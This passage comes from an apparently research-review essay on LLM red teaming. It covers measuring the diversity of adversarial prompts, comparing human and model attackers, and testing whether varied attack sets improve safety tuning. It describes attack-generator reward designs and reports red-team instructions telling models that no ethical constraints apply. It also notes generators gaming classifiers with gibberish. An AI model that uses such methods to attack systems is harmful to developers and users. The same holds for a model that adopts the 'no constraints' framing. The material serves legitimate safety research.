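| Wang and colleagues' method | 97% | 99% | 97% |

After training on success alone, the attacker reached fewer cells than before, which is further evidence of narrowing, measured here with labels instead of embeddings. The 97% to 99% coverage is less surprising, because the method trained on the same categories that the researchers then counted. Coverage also includes cells whose prompts did little harm.

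*T-MAP* (2026) applies a grid of risk categories and attack styles to AI agents, and its judge evaluates the agent's whole sequence of actions, not just a reply. *Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety* (2026) evolves short descriptions of strategies instead of full prompts, which makes the search space smaller but easier for people to read.

Other successors drop the preset grid, which can't have a cell for a harm that nobody listed. Shelar and Desell (2026), in *Diversifying Toxicity Search in Large Language Models Through Speciation*, cluster prompts into "species" during the search and aim to maximise the sum of each species' best toxicity score. Three species with best scores of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4 total 1.5, which beats a single species with a best score of 0.7. The distance between prompts depends 70% on their embeddings and 30% on the kinds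 of toxicity in the responses, so two similar prompts can count as different if they cause different failures.

Over five runs, the highest toxicity score was about 0.73 with species and 0.47 without, and the prompts found with species also covered more topics. Variety therefore doesn't always reduce success, at least in a short search that might otherwise get stuck. But all the scores came from a single toxicity classifier, and the researchers caution that species help only if the clusters are coherent. *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models* (2026) also forms species without a grid, using only the text of the prompts.

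### Separating goals from prompts

In *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024) divided red teaming into two stages. First, a language model produced a long list of goals, each with a criterion for judging whether an attack had achieved it. For harmful requests, the researchers derived the goals from Anthropic's human-written data. In the second stage, they trained an attacker to make several attempts at each goal.

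The reward multiplies four scores:

reward = success × similarity to an example for the goal × difference from earlier attempts × brevity

The similarity score applies only to the first attempt and the difference score only to later ones. Multiplying the scores stops the attacker from giving up on one aim. An attack with 0.9 for success and 0.1 for difference gets 0.09, while one with 0.5 for both gets 0.25, although their averages are equal. The researchers included brevity because the attacker could otherwise appear more varied by adding arbitrary text.

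Attacks on the same goal resemble one another, so the researchers also tried a version of the difference score that measures mainly style. They removed the directions in the embeddings that represent the goals and compared what remained.

The two stages address the two causes of repetition that Deng, Brucks and Toubia identified. The list of goals gives the attacker different starting points, and the difference score counteracts the attacker's fixation on its earlier attempts. In terms of creativity scores, the list provides flexibility and the difference score rewards originality within a session.

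The researchers tested the methods on GPT-4 Turbo. Diversity is a cosine distance.

| | Diversity | Style diversity | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting without training | 0.24 | 0.67 | 0.01 |
| Success only | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.96 |
| Curiosity | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.69 |
| Goals, trained on one attempt | 0.11 | 0.31 | 0.89 |
| Goals, trained on several attempts | 0.15 | 0.38 | 0.86 |
| Goals, several attempts, style reward | 0.14 | 0.48 | 0.79 |

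The last method produced much more varied attacks than success-only training, with a moderately lower success rate. Training on style diversity gave it an advantage on that measure, but it also scored higher than the curiosity method on overall diversity. The curiosity method's success rate varied enormously across its three runs, and its attacks looked fairly uniform to the researchers despite their diversity scores.

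The success rates above count any response that a general moderation classifier flagged, whether or not it met the attack's goal. By the goals' own criteria, the success rate was only 0.15 for the attacker trained on one attempt and 0.03 for those trained on several. The attackers had mostly learned to elicit responses that the classifier would flag, regardless of the goal. A long list of goals therefore doesn't guarantee a wide range of failures, and a red team should check each response against the goal it was meant to achieve. This problem didn't arise with prompt injections, where the goal's criterion was the only measure of success.

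### Rewarding new strategies

Recent work has moved towards the strategy-level reward that Bullwinkel and colleagues called for. *PIPETTE* (2026) finds that attackers can satisfy diversity bonuses by rewording a few strategies, and that their estimated coverage of unseen attacks stops growing during training. Its program keeps a rolling dictionary of strategies and rewards attacks it doesn't yet cover. This is closer to rewarding flexibility than originality, because a new wording of a known strategy should earn little reward.

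*CoFiBreak* (2026) shows that embedding distance partly reflects the harmful intent of an attack, the same problem that led Beutel and colleagues to remove the goal from their embeddings. It rewards a wider range of strategies and variety in content that doesn't depend on intent. Against several leading models, it found 1.6 to 2.0 times as many successful detailed strategies as the strongest alternative. Computing the reward costs about $24 per training run. The list of strategies is fixed, so the program can't add new ones as they emerge, and an attacker might learn to produce whatever the labelling model labels as a different strategy.

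Tava's procedure would be a good way to test these rewards. A researcher could train several attackers on success alone and several with a strategy reward, using the same requests and number of updates. Coders who don't know which attacker wrote each prompt could then label the successful attacks with a different taxonomy from the one in the reward. This would show whether the strategy reward produces new strategies and whether training on success alone causes the narrowing.

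## Comparing human and model prompt writers fairly

A red team that can afford both human writers and a model needs to know which failures each is likely to find. Creativity researchers have often compared people's ideas with models', but the results depend heavily on how they set up the comparison. Direct comparisons on red-teaming tasks mostly measure whether attacks succeed, so most of the evidence on variety comes from studies of product ideas and divergent-thinking tests.

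### A protocol for the comparison

Suppose 40 people and 40 model sessions each write ten prompts on the same harm topics for the same target model. The rules below combine precautions from several studies.

| Rule | What happens without it |
|---|---|
| Give both sources the same instructions, examples and feedback | The source with more help succeeds more often |
| Use as many sessions as people, with the same number of prompts from each | The larger pool reaches more categories |
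| Draw random nominal groups of several sizes from each source | A result for single writers may not hold for pools |
| Hide the source from coders and judges | Differences in style affect the labels |
| Fix either the number of attempts or the cost, and state which | Equal cost favours the model, which writes far more prompts for the same money |
| Report success, flexibility and originality separately | A high success rate can conceal a narrow set |

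Red teams usually instruct people and models differently. In their 2026 review, Feffer and colleagues found that instructions for models typically assign a role and often state that no ethical constraints apply. Instructions for people tend to start with the aim of the exercise and frequently list forbidden actions. If a researcher compares people and models without changing these instructions, the model may succeed more often partly because only the people had to respect limits.

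Feedback can also bias the comparison. In the simulation by Feffer and colleagues, the model's attacks didn't work until a program had rewritten them in response to the target's replies. Either both the human and model writers should get the target's replies or neither should.

What should count as one model "writer" is less obvious. In *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity*, Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues (2026) compared models with 50 MBA students who had proposed products for college students in 2021, before chatbots were common. They measured the diversity of each pool of ideas as 1 minus the average similarity between the ideas.

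| Source of the ideas | Diversity |
|---|---|
| Students | 0.773 |
| Models from four companies, pooled | 0.763 |
| GPT-4o with random personas | 0.757 |
| GPT-4o, solving problems that students had picked | 0.739 |
| GPT-4o, plain request for 100 ideas at a time | 0.679 |
| GPT-4o, one idea per session | 0.452 |

Comparing 40 people with 40 plain sessions of one model makes the sample sizes equal but shows the model at its worst, because the sessions start from nearly the same state and have no access to one another's ideas. Researchers should add a second condition that uses the best setup known for the model, and report both results.

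Random nominal groups show how variety grows as writers are added. Suppose one person covers five cells on average and one model session covers six, but four random people together cover 16 different cells and four sessions cover only nine. The model is then ahead for single writers but far behind for groups of four. Drawing a thousand random groups of each size makes these averages precise, but the evidence still comes from only 40 people.

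Coders who recognise model-written prompts may group them together because they sound alike, or rate them as more original because they are polished. Coders can label harm topics from versions rewritten in one plain style, but they need the originals to label tactics. People judging whether a prompt succeeded need to see the target model's reply to the original prompt, but they should not know who wrote the prompt.

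Whether people and models are compared at equal numbers of attempts or at equal cost can make a large difference. The 20 participants in *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026) made 82 attempts in about 15 hours in total, with an average of 6.7 exchanges per attempt, and 52 attempts succeeded. If people are paid $20 an hour and a model writes a prompt for one cent, $300 buys either 82 human attempts or 30,000 model prompts.

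*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) also points out that open contests attract many inexperienced people, so the average contestant is a poor measure of what skilled attackers can do. It is best to plot the number of failure types against both attempts and cost.

Originality scores need a comparison pool with equal numbers of people and model sessions. Suppose half of the people use one cell, half of the sessions use another, and neither source uses the other's cell. In a pool of 40 people and 40 sessions, both cells have a rarity of 1 − 20/80, or 0.75. With 400 sessions instead of 40, the rarity of the people's cell rises to 0.95 and that of the model's cell falls to 0.55, although neither source has become more or less inventive.

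### Which source has the better average idea

Models and people perform about equally well across many creative tasks. *Generative AI and Creativity* (Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined 28 studies with 8,214 participants. In 100 comparisons of models with people working unaided, people's creative performance was on average 0.05 standard deviations higher (Hedges' g = −0.05), a non-significant difference. The pattern of results suggested that some studies favourable to models were missing, and correcting for this changed the estimate to +0.36, in favour of models.

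The average doesn't reliably indicate how models and people compare on a particular task, because results varied widely. Models did better on the Alternate Uses Task (+0.86), while people did better on creative writing (−0.72). Writing an adversarial prompt resembles both tasks in some ways, so we can't tell from the meta-analysis which source would do better at it. The most common models in the meta-analysis were GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, which are now old.

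Models often match or beat the average person on divergent-thinking tests, but the most creative people can still beat the models, according to the summary of earlier work in *Multi-agent AI systems outperform human teams in creativity* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026). The paper's own study used more practical problems, such as reducing plastic waste, and invented ones, such as a pandemic that spreads when people say "sorry".

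The human participants were 462 people in 114 teams of three or six. Each team worked on three problems and had up to 12 minutes to agree on one idea for each. Teams of three or six model agents worked on the same problems under 71 combinations of model, team size, persona and discussion format. GPT-4.1 then rewrote every idea in the same plain style at about 100 words, and five judges rated the ideas without knowing their source. The creativity score is novelty multiplied by usefulness, each scaled from 0 to 1.

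| | Human teams | Model teams |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas | 341 | 4,541 |
| Novelty | 0.309 | 0.532 |
| Usefulness | 0.569 | 0.583 |
| Creativity | 0.151 | 0.297 |

The difference in creativity is 1.50 standard deviations, which is very large. It is hard to attribute this to polished writing, because the ratings were blind and the style was uniform. The judges rated novelty relative to the other solutions, most of which came from models, so any effect of that comparison should have favored the human ideas.

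However, most of the advantage appears without teamwork between agents, since single agents already scored between 0.253 and 0.306. The best team setup for each model did better than a single agent, but Hu and colleagues chose it after seeing the scores, which exaggerates the benefit of teams.

The human teams also had to take turns speaking, which usually reduces the number of ideas. The study had no nominal groups, in which people work separately and then pool their ideas, so it can't show how the models would compare with people working that way.

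Comparing the best ideas gives the models an advantage, because there were 13 times as many model ideas and so more chances at an exceptional score. The best model idea scored 0.77 and the best human idea 0.48. The 95th percentiles are a fairer comparison, and the models still scored higher (0.47 against 0.31). None of these figures measures how different the ideas were from one another.

### How models can have better ideas but a narrower pool

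Terwiesch and colleagues assessed both quality and variety in the same set of ideas. They randomly sampled 200 student ideas, then had GPT-4 write 100 ideas from the instructions given to the students and another 100 after seeing six successful earlier ideas. College-age Americans rated how likely they would be to buy each product, and another group rated novelty.

| | Students | GPT-4 | GPT-4 with examples |
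|---|---|---|---|
| Average purchase intent | 40.4% | 46.4% | 49.3% |
| Average novelty | 40.6% | 36.7% | 36.1% |
| Ideas among the 40 most wanted | 5 of 200 | 15 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| Average similarity within the pool | 0.22 | 0.41 | 0.43 |

GPT-4's ideas were seven times as likely as the students' to be among the 40 most wanted, but they were also much more alike. A set of ideas can do well on average and still lack variety, because the average depends on each idea separately and variety depends on how similar the ideas are to each other. GPT-4's ideas were mostly products that many people would plausibly buy. The students' ideas covered more unusual needs, and people tended to want a student's idea less the further it was from anything GPT-4 proposed.

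Differences in wording explain little of either result. When an LLM rewrote the students' ideas in GPT-4's style, purchase intent hardly changed. Rephrasing all 400 ideas left 80% to 90% of the difference in similarity.

Models' answers are also less varied than people's on divergent-thinking tests. Terwiesch and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which people and GPT-4 imagined the consequences of unlikely events. The original researchers had found GPT-4 more creative, but its 1,710 answers had an average similarity of 0.27, compared with 0.11 for 1,781 answers from people. GPT-3, an older model, was only slightly less varied than Dutch students when listing uses for objects (average similarity of 0.19 against 0.17). Across five datasets from four studies, the model ideas were less varied in every comparison.

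These measures all use embeddings. The main one is the mean pairwise measure that Su and colleagues advise against, although two others gave similar results. The newest model dates from February 2025, so the size of the gap may have changed. It may not have shrunk, since in the fitness-product experiments one newer model's sessions started even closer together than GPT-4o's.

Personas also affect individual ideas differently from the pool as a whole. Random personas raised GPT-4o's diversity from 0.679 to 0.757 in the product study. In the study by Hu and colleagues, giving each GPT-4.1 agent in a team a different persona lowered the average novelty of the team's ideas from 0.541 to 0.480 and left overall creativity unchanged. A researcher who rated only individual ideas would probably conclude that personas don't help.

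If adversarial prompts behave like product ideas, a model might succeed with 60 of 100 prompts but expose only five types of failure, while people might succeed with 30 of 100 and expose 12. The model would have the higher success rate, but people would show more flexibility among their successful prompts.

### Direct comparisons in red teaming

The largest direct comparison comes from Crucible, an online platform where players try to make protected models reveal secrets. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 challenges. The researchers work for Dreadnode, which runs Crucible. Users who automated at least some of their attempts solved 69.5% of the challenges they tried with automation, compared with 47.6% for users who worked only by hand.

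The paper reports an average of 472.5 attempts per automated session and 8.0 per manual session. These figures fit the total almost exactly as averages for each combination of user and challenge. They can't be averages per session, because 868 automated sessions of that length would contain about 410,000 attempts, nearly twice the total. If they are averages per combination, automated users made about 680 attempts for every challenge solved, while manual users made about 17. Automation does better when attempts are unlimited, but it looks far less efficient per attempt.

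Even that comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the method, because users had more reason to write a script for a hard challenge, and those who could write one were probably more skilled. Mulla and colleagues also initially labelled sessions with over 1,000 requests as automated and those with ten or fewer as manual, so some of the difference in the number of attempts comes from the labelling rule.

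"Automated" also means that a script sent the prompts, whether or not a model wrote them. The study is good evidence that persistence helps, but its solve rates can't show how many different methods either group found, because a player needs only one working method to solve a challenge.

In *AutoRedTeamer*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2025) report that their program, which writes test prompts for 314 categories of risk, matches the diversity of AIR-Bench, a human-curated set covering the same categories. Their evidence is a plot of embeddings for successful prompts from three broader categories, in which the program's prompts spread about as widely as the human-curated ones. They don't give a diversity score for either set.

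Plotting only successful prompts could also favour the program. Against one Llama 3 model, 90% of the program's prompts succeeded, compared with 21% of AIR-Bench's. If both sets started at the same size, the program would have over four times as many points on the plot. The success rates aren't comparable either, because the program revised its prompts in response to failures, while AIR-Bench's prompts stayed fixed. A much better test would take equal random samples from both sets, before and after refinement, and count the cells each sample covers, using blind labels.

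### What each source adds to a mixed pool

A red team that can use prompts from both people and a model needs to know what each source would add to the other. Suppose 100 prompts from people expose 24 types of failure and 100 from a model expose 18, with 12 types in common. Together they expose 30 types, of which 12 come only from the human prompts and six only from the model's.

These counts exaggerate the benefit of mixing, because another 100 prompts from the same source would also have found something new. The researcher should therefore collect a second batch from each source:

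| First 100 prompts | Types found | With 100 more from people | With 100 more from the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 24 | 28 | 30 |
| Model | 18 | 30 | 20 |

A team that starts with people gains six types by switching to the model and four by continuing with people, so the switch itself adds about two. A team that starts with the model gains 12 types by bringing in people, compared with two by continuing with the model. The team could also use the overlap between the two sources to make a capture-recapture estimate of how many types both missed.

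Cost can change the decision, because at the earlier prices another 100 human prompts would cost about $370 and another 100 model prompts $1. The team could run the model until new types become rare, then spend the rest of its budget on human writers.

Whether people are still needed depends on how much a larger pool of model outputs would cover. Terwiesch and colleagues increased the number of GPT-4o ideas from 100 to 1,000 and measured the distance from each student idea to the closest model idea. The average fell from 0.546 to 0.478, and the distance for the most isolated student idea fell only from 0.762 to 0.711. They describe the model's coverage as approaching the human level, but a 12% drop for ten times as many ideas only weakly supports that. The average was still falling at 1,000, so larger pools would probably reduce it further, but some student ideas may remain far from any model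 idea.

People and models can also do different parts of the job. In one of the product study's conditions, GPT-4o wrote ten new solutions to the problem behind each student idea and kept one at random. This raised diversity from 0.679 to 0.739. For red teaming, people could supply situations from their own work or community, and a model could turn each into several prompts with different tactics. *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming* (Zhang, Suh and colleagues, 2025) also argues for combining automation with people who understand local context, but it is an opinion piece without new data.

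Mulla and colleagues also recommend combining the two, with people devising strategies and programs testing variations, but their data don't clearly support this. Users who combined manual and automated sessions solved 63.1% of challenges, while those who only automated solved 76.9%. Some users may have combined methods because a challenge was hard, so combining isn't necessarily worse.

### Showing model suggestions to people

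Pools that combine human and model prompts are most useful when the people and the model write independently. If people see a model's suggestions while they write, their prompts may become more similar to the model's and to one another's.

Holzner and colleagues found that people who worked with AI had somewhat more creative ideas than people who worked without it (+0.27), but their ideas were much less diverse (−0.86). The diversity estimate comes from only six comparisons in four studies, mostly of stories, research proposals and business ideas. It doesn't include the experiment by Ashkinaze and colleagues, in which seeing many AI-written ideas made people's ideas more diverse.

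The effect may depend on how varied the suggestions are. If 20 writers each ask the same model the same question, they will probably get similar suggestions and start from similar ideas. Writers who see widely different suggestions have less reason to converge.

In the *PersonaTeaming* study with 11 practitioners, Deng and colleagues found that the AI's suggestions led people to try attacks they wouldn't have thought of themselves, even when they didn't follow the suggestions closely. This could make each person's prompts more varied without doing the same for the pool. If ten writers all adopt the same new tactic for the same harm, each reaches one more cell, but the pool gains only one cell in total.

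A red team could test this by having all its writers work alone for 20 minutes, then showing suggestions to a random half while the others continue unaided. It would draw nominal groups of equal size from each half and compare the cells they reached in the second period. The prompts from the first period would show whether the two halves differed from the start, and would also give the team human ideas that no model had influenced. The team could give each writer different suggestions to limit convergence, and record them so that coders can check how often writers copied.

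## Testing whether a more varied set is a better one

Red teams want a varied set of prompts because it should reveal failures before attackers or other testers find them, and because a model trained on it should resist prompts unlike those in the set. A diversity score doesn't measure either benefit directly, so somebody has to check whether sets with higher scores do better on both. Psychologists use the term "predictive validity" for how well a score predicts outcomes like these.

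### What divergent-thinking tests predict

Haase and colleagues cite a 2015 meta-analysis in which divergent thinking had an average correlation of .27 with other measures related to creativity. This was the strongest correlation among the individual differences it compared, but divergent thinking still accounts for only about 7% of the variation in those measures. If we pick two people at random, the one with the higher divergent-thinking score will also score higher on another of these measures about 59% of the time.

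The 7% figure may not apply to prompt sets. Training, effort and opportunity all come between a person's test score and their achievements, while a diversity score directly describes the prompts that a developer will use. The correlation between variety and quality could be much higher for prompt sets, or it could be negative if varied prompts tend to be weak.

The meta-analysis shows that a sensible measure of variety can be a weak predictor, but weak predictors are still useful for choosing among many candidates. If the correlation for prompt sets were also .27, the most diverse tenth of sets would be about half a standard deviation better than average. Choosing between two sets with similar diversity scores would be little better than guessing.

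Red teams can also run a stronger test than psychologists can, by assembling sets of prompts that differ in variety and little else and comparing the results. Psychologists can't assign people a level of divergent thinking, so other traits may explain the correlation.

### Safety tuning on more and less varied prompts

Safety tuning trains a model to respond safely to harmful prompts. Zhao and colleagues compared prompts from three attack generators: one trained only on success, the curiosity method, and their own DiveR-CT. They kept only the successful prompts, paired each with one of 50 refusals, and mixed these pairs with twice as many ordinary instructions. They then tuned a GPT-2 model on the mixture, using three random seeds per generator.

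In tests on three outside collections of harmful prompts, models tuned on DiveR-CT's prompts resisted best, followed by those tuned on the curiosity method's prompts. The results are in a chart, so the ranking is clearer than the size of the differences.

The comparison between DiveR-CT and the curiosity method is the most useful, because both had a success rate of about 69% and the fixed mix made the training sets equal in size. DiveR-CT's prompts were more varied, but a second classifier that neither generator had trained against also labeled more of its attacks successful. Some of DiveR-CT's advantage may therefore come from more prompts that were really harmful. The researchers also checked general ability on four benchmarks, but these wouldn't show whether the models had started refusing harmless requests.

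In *TRIDENT*, Wu, Mao and colleagues (2025) tried to vary one kind of diversity at a time. They tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 3,000 harmful prompts paired with safe responses. For comparison, they made two sets with less varied vocabulary, one by rewriting the prompts in simpler words and one by selecting prompts that shared the most wording. Averaged over seven benchmarks, attacks succeeded 27% of the time before tuning, 19% after tuning on either of the less varied sets, and 12% after tuning on the original prompts. The rewritten set is the better comparison, since selecting prompts with similar wording probably also removed some topics.

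In a second test, they disguised the same requests using either one method or a mixture of six. Average attack success was 24% and 20% after tuning on the two single-method sets, and 10% after tuning on the mixture. But the mixture included a disguised prompt only if it had already got past the model, so its prompts were probably more effective as well as more varied. One benchmark also used a disguise that only the mixture included. Without that benchmark, the averages are 20%, 17% and 10%.

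The safe responses paired with the prompts may matter more than the prompts' variety. In another comparison by Wu and colleagues, again with 3,000 prompts per set, the intentions in Anthropic's 2022 data were more evenly spread than those in AART (an entropy of 5.51 against 5.19). Yet attacks from AdvBench succeeded 46% of the time after tuning on Anthropic's data and 15% after tuning on AART. Wu and colleagues wrote new responses for AART but apparently used the existing ones for Anthropic's data.

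Kwon and colleagues tuned a small Qwen model on prompts from one attack generator at a time, then attacked it with prompts from the others. They counted unique attacks by clustering the successful ones among 1,024 attempts.

| Source of the tuning prompts | Unique attacks | Success before tuning | Success of Stable-GFlowNet after tuning | Success of GFlowNet after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GFlowNet | 18 | 94% | 22.5% | 4.7% |
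| Rainbow Teaming | 33 | 66% | 83.2% | 64.1% |
| Jailbreak-R1 | 75 | 7% | 56.3% | 19.9% |
| Stable-GFlowNet | 134 | 93% | 0.8% | 0.03% |

The two GFlowNet generators had almost the same success rate but very different numbers of unique attacks. Tuning on the varied prompts stopped nearly all the narrow generator's attacks, while tuning on the narrow prompts left 22.5% of the varied generator's attacks working.

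In the other rows, training on a set with more unique attacks did not always give better protection. GFlowNet had the fewest unique attacks, but tuning on its prompts protected better against Stable-GFlowNet than tuning on prompts from Rainbow Teaming or Jailbreak-R1. This is probably because the two GFlowNet generators are closely related.

Attacks from less closely related generators provide weaker evidence that variety helps. Jailbreak-R1's success rate fell from 7.4% to 3.0% after tuning on the narrow GFlowNet prompts and to 0.6% after tuning on the varied ones. Rainbow Teaming's fell from 66% to 0.3% with the narrow prompts and 0.2% with the varied ones, so variety made almost no difference.

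Samvelyan and colleagues reported that tuning Llama 2 on prompts from Rainbow Teaming made it much more resistant to attack. They generated 15 archives of 100 prompts each, tuned the model on 12 and tested it on the other three. The attack success rate fell from 92% to 0.3% according to one judge and from 95% to 0.7% according to another, with little loss of general ability. The success rate of attacks from PAIR, a different program, fell from 14% to 0%.

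However, the test archives came from the same program and covered the same 100 cells as the training archives, which made the tuned model look much safer than it was. When the researchers ran Rainbow Teaming again on that model, the new attacks had a success rate of 39%. They also did not compare the result with training on a less varied set, so the improvement could have come from training on any 1,200 successful attacks.

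| Comparison | Includes a less varied set | Equal size | Equal success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues, DiveR-CT and curiosity | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Wu and colleagues, vocabulary | Yes | Yes | Unclear |
| Wu and colleagues, disguises | Yes | Yes | No |
| Kwon and colleagues, two GFlowNets | Yes | Unclear | Yes |
| Samvelyan and colleagues | No | Not applicable | Not applicable |

The comparisons by Zhao and Wu therefore separate diversity from quantity, and only Zhao's also matches success rates. Neither comparison holds everything else constant.

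Other evidence is mixed. *Learning diverse attacks on large language models* (2024) reports that models tuned on its varied prompts resisted attacks from other reinforcement-learning methods. *Exposing Long-Tail Safety Failures in Large Language Models* (2026) varied the harmful replies used in tuning instead of the prompts. Tuning on the most varied replies reduced attack success from 75% to 24%, while tuning on replies from two other sampling methods reduced it to 36% and 41%.

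*Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) found less benefit from varied training for guard models, which detect bad behaviour by other models. It compared one guard trained on several kinds of failure with the combined results of guards each trained on fewer kinds. The more varied training reliably improved detection of scheming, but it had little effect on detection of some other failures or made it worse. Detecting failures is different from resisting attacks, but this result suggests that more varied data does not always generalise better.

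Bullwinkel and colleagues trained a target model alongside their attacker. Attack success fell from 23.7% to 1.7% on one benchmark but only from 39.3% to 24.0% on DAN, a collection of jailbreaks unlike the attacker's. They suggest the attacker's narrow range may explain the smaller drop on DAN, but they didn't test this by training another target against more varied attacks.

### Trivial and unrealistic variety

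A writer can easily increase variety by adding trivial details or writing prompts that nobody would send. Some of DiveR-CT's sample attacks are surreal insults that real users are unlikely to write. Training on such prompts could take up effort better directed at common requests.

One option is to measure realism separately, as *Jailbreak-Zero* (2026) does with perplexity, which is lower when a language model assigns a text higher probability. Requiring low perplexity helps exclude gibberish, but a fluent prompt can still describe an absurd situation.

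Another approach is to compare prompts with a curated collection. At a success rate of about 69%, DiveR-CT's prompts shared more wording with one such collection than the curiosity method's did, with BLEU scores of 0.070 and 0.040. Prompts from an untrained generator scored 0.170 but almost never succeeded, so prompts that resemble known attacks are not necessarily effective.

A team shouldn't always exclude strange prompts, since attackers may use anything that works. It could label each prompt as one an ordinary user might send or one only a deliberate attacker would, then report diversity separately for each group. Otherwise, a large number of strange prompts could hide a narrow range of ordinary ones.

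### When the score becomes the target

A diversity score is weaker evidence when the generator was rewarded for it. *ToxiPrompt* (Lee and Lee, 2026) rewards its generator partly for a low Self-BLEU score, uses Self-BLEU to help choose the best version, and then reports Self-BLEU as a main result. Its score of 0.030, much lower than the next best method's 0.232, shows that the generator reuses little wording, but it's weak evidence that the generator finds more kinds of failure.

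Success scores have the same problem. Kwon and colleagues found that without a check on fluency, their generator produced no successful attacks. The classifier assigned harm scores of about 0.2 to 0.3 to gibberish, and the generator ended up producing gibberish to get those scores. A filter that rejected prompts containing very improbable words raised the number of unique attacks to 108.

*CoFiBreak* gives its diversity reward only to attacks above a threshold of effectiveness, so a generator can't earn the reward with failed attacks. It could still earn the reward with rewordings that the labelling model mislabels.

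A better safeguard is to keep at least one measure out of both training and selecting the final version. Someone should also read a random sample of prompts, as Beutel and colleagues did when they noticed that attacks with a high diversity score looked very similar. People can game scores too, so a red team that pays for new cells shouldn't use the number of cells as its only evidence of variety.

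### Breadth against depth

A set with one prompt for each of 100 harms may be less useful than one that covers the ten worst harms thoroughly. Zhao and colleagues treat all attacks above their harm threshold equally. This makes sense for small differences in classifier scores, which often reflect the classifier's confidence more than the severity of the harm, but it doesn't justify giving insults and weapons instructions equal attention.

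Wu and colleagues tested the effect of breadth by tuning one model on prompts from two categories of harm and another on prompts from all 14. The first model was slightly safer than the second in those two categories but less safe in the other 12.

Severity can justify adding prompts on a topic the team has already studied more than others. Suppose ten more prompts about weapons would reveal two new failures worth 25 severity points each, while ten more about insults would reveal five worth 1 point each. The weapons prompts would add 50 points and the insult prompts 5.

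Testing one topic in depth also requires variety, so a team should set a minimum number of tactics for each severe harm and report flexibility both within that harm and across the whole set.

### A validation study

No published study appears to have tested whether a diversity score predicts which failures independent sources will later find. The study below tests this, along with how diversity affects training, using prompt sets of equal size and success rate. The numbers are illustrative.

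1. **Build a pool.** People and models write several thousand prompts on ten harm topics. The researchers run them on one fixed version of a target model, two people judge each reply, and coders label the tactics.
2. **Draw the sets.** Every set has 400 prompts, 40 on each topic, and exactly 200 of them succeed. Narrow sets use two tactics per topic and so cover 20 cells, while broad sets use eight and cover 80. The researchers match the sets for severity, prompt length, language and the share from each generator.
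3. **Repeat the draw.** They draw ten narrow and ten broad sets, varying which two tactics the narrow sets use, so that the result doesn't depend on one unusually good or bad tactic.
4. **Collect outside failures.** After fixing the sets, they gather 300 distinct failures of the same model version: 100 from a public contest, 100 from user reports and 100 from an attack program that doesn't use their categories. None of these sources contributed to the pool.
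5. **Test discovery.** Coders who don't know which sets are broad judge whether each outside failure exploits a weakness that a set's successful prompts had already revealed.
6. **Test training.** The researchers tune a separate copy of the model on each set, with the same style of safe responses, the same ordinary instructions and the same number of training steps. They then count how many of the 300 failures still work and how many harmless requests each copy refuses.

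The two kinds of set differ only in their range of tactics. Both cover the same topics, because a narrow set that left out whole topics would almost certainly miss more failures. A second study could vary the topics and keep the tactics constant.

The coders in the discovery test should judge the actual weaknesses, not just compare category labels. Otherwise the broad sets could score higher only because they contain more labels. Outside failures that closely resemble prompts in a set should stay in the test, since predicting such failures is one of the set's purposes.

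The repeated draws matter because training results vary by chance. When Bullwinkel and colleagues ran their full training procedure with three random seeds, the standard deviation was 5 to 6 percentage points on two of their benchmarks. If the standard deviation between sets of the same kind were 8 points, a comparison using ten sets of each kind would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 11 points between their averages.

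The researchers could also draw narrow sets with 800 prompts and the same 50% success rate. If models tuned on these sets did as well as models tuned on the broad sets, the added variety would help about as much as doubling the number of prompts.

To find out which diversity score best predicts the results, they could add 20 sets with 30 to 70 cells each and correlate each score with the results. With 40 sets in total, only large differences between scores would be clear, because a correlation of .27 would have a 95% interval from about −.05 to .54.

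The researchers should decide in advance what counts as success. One reasonable rule is that the broad sets must do better on at least two of the three outside sources, without making the tuned models refuse more harmless requests. They should also report severe failures separately from mild ones.
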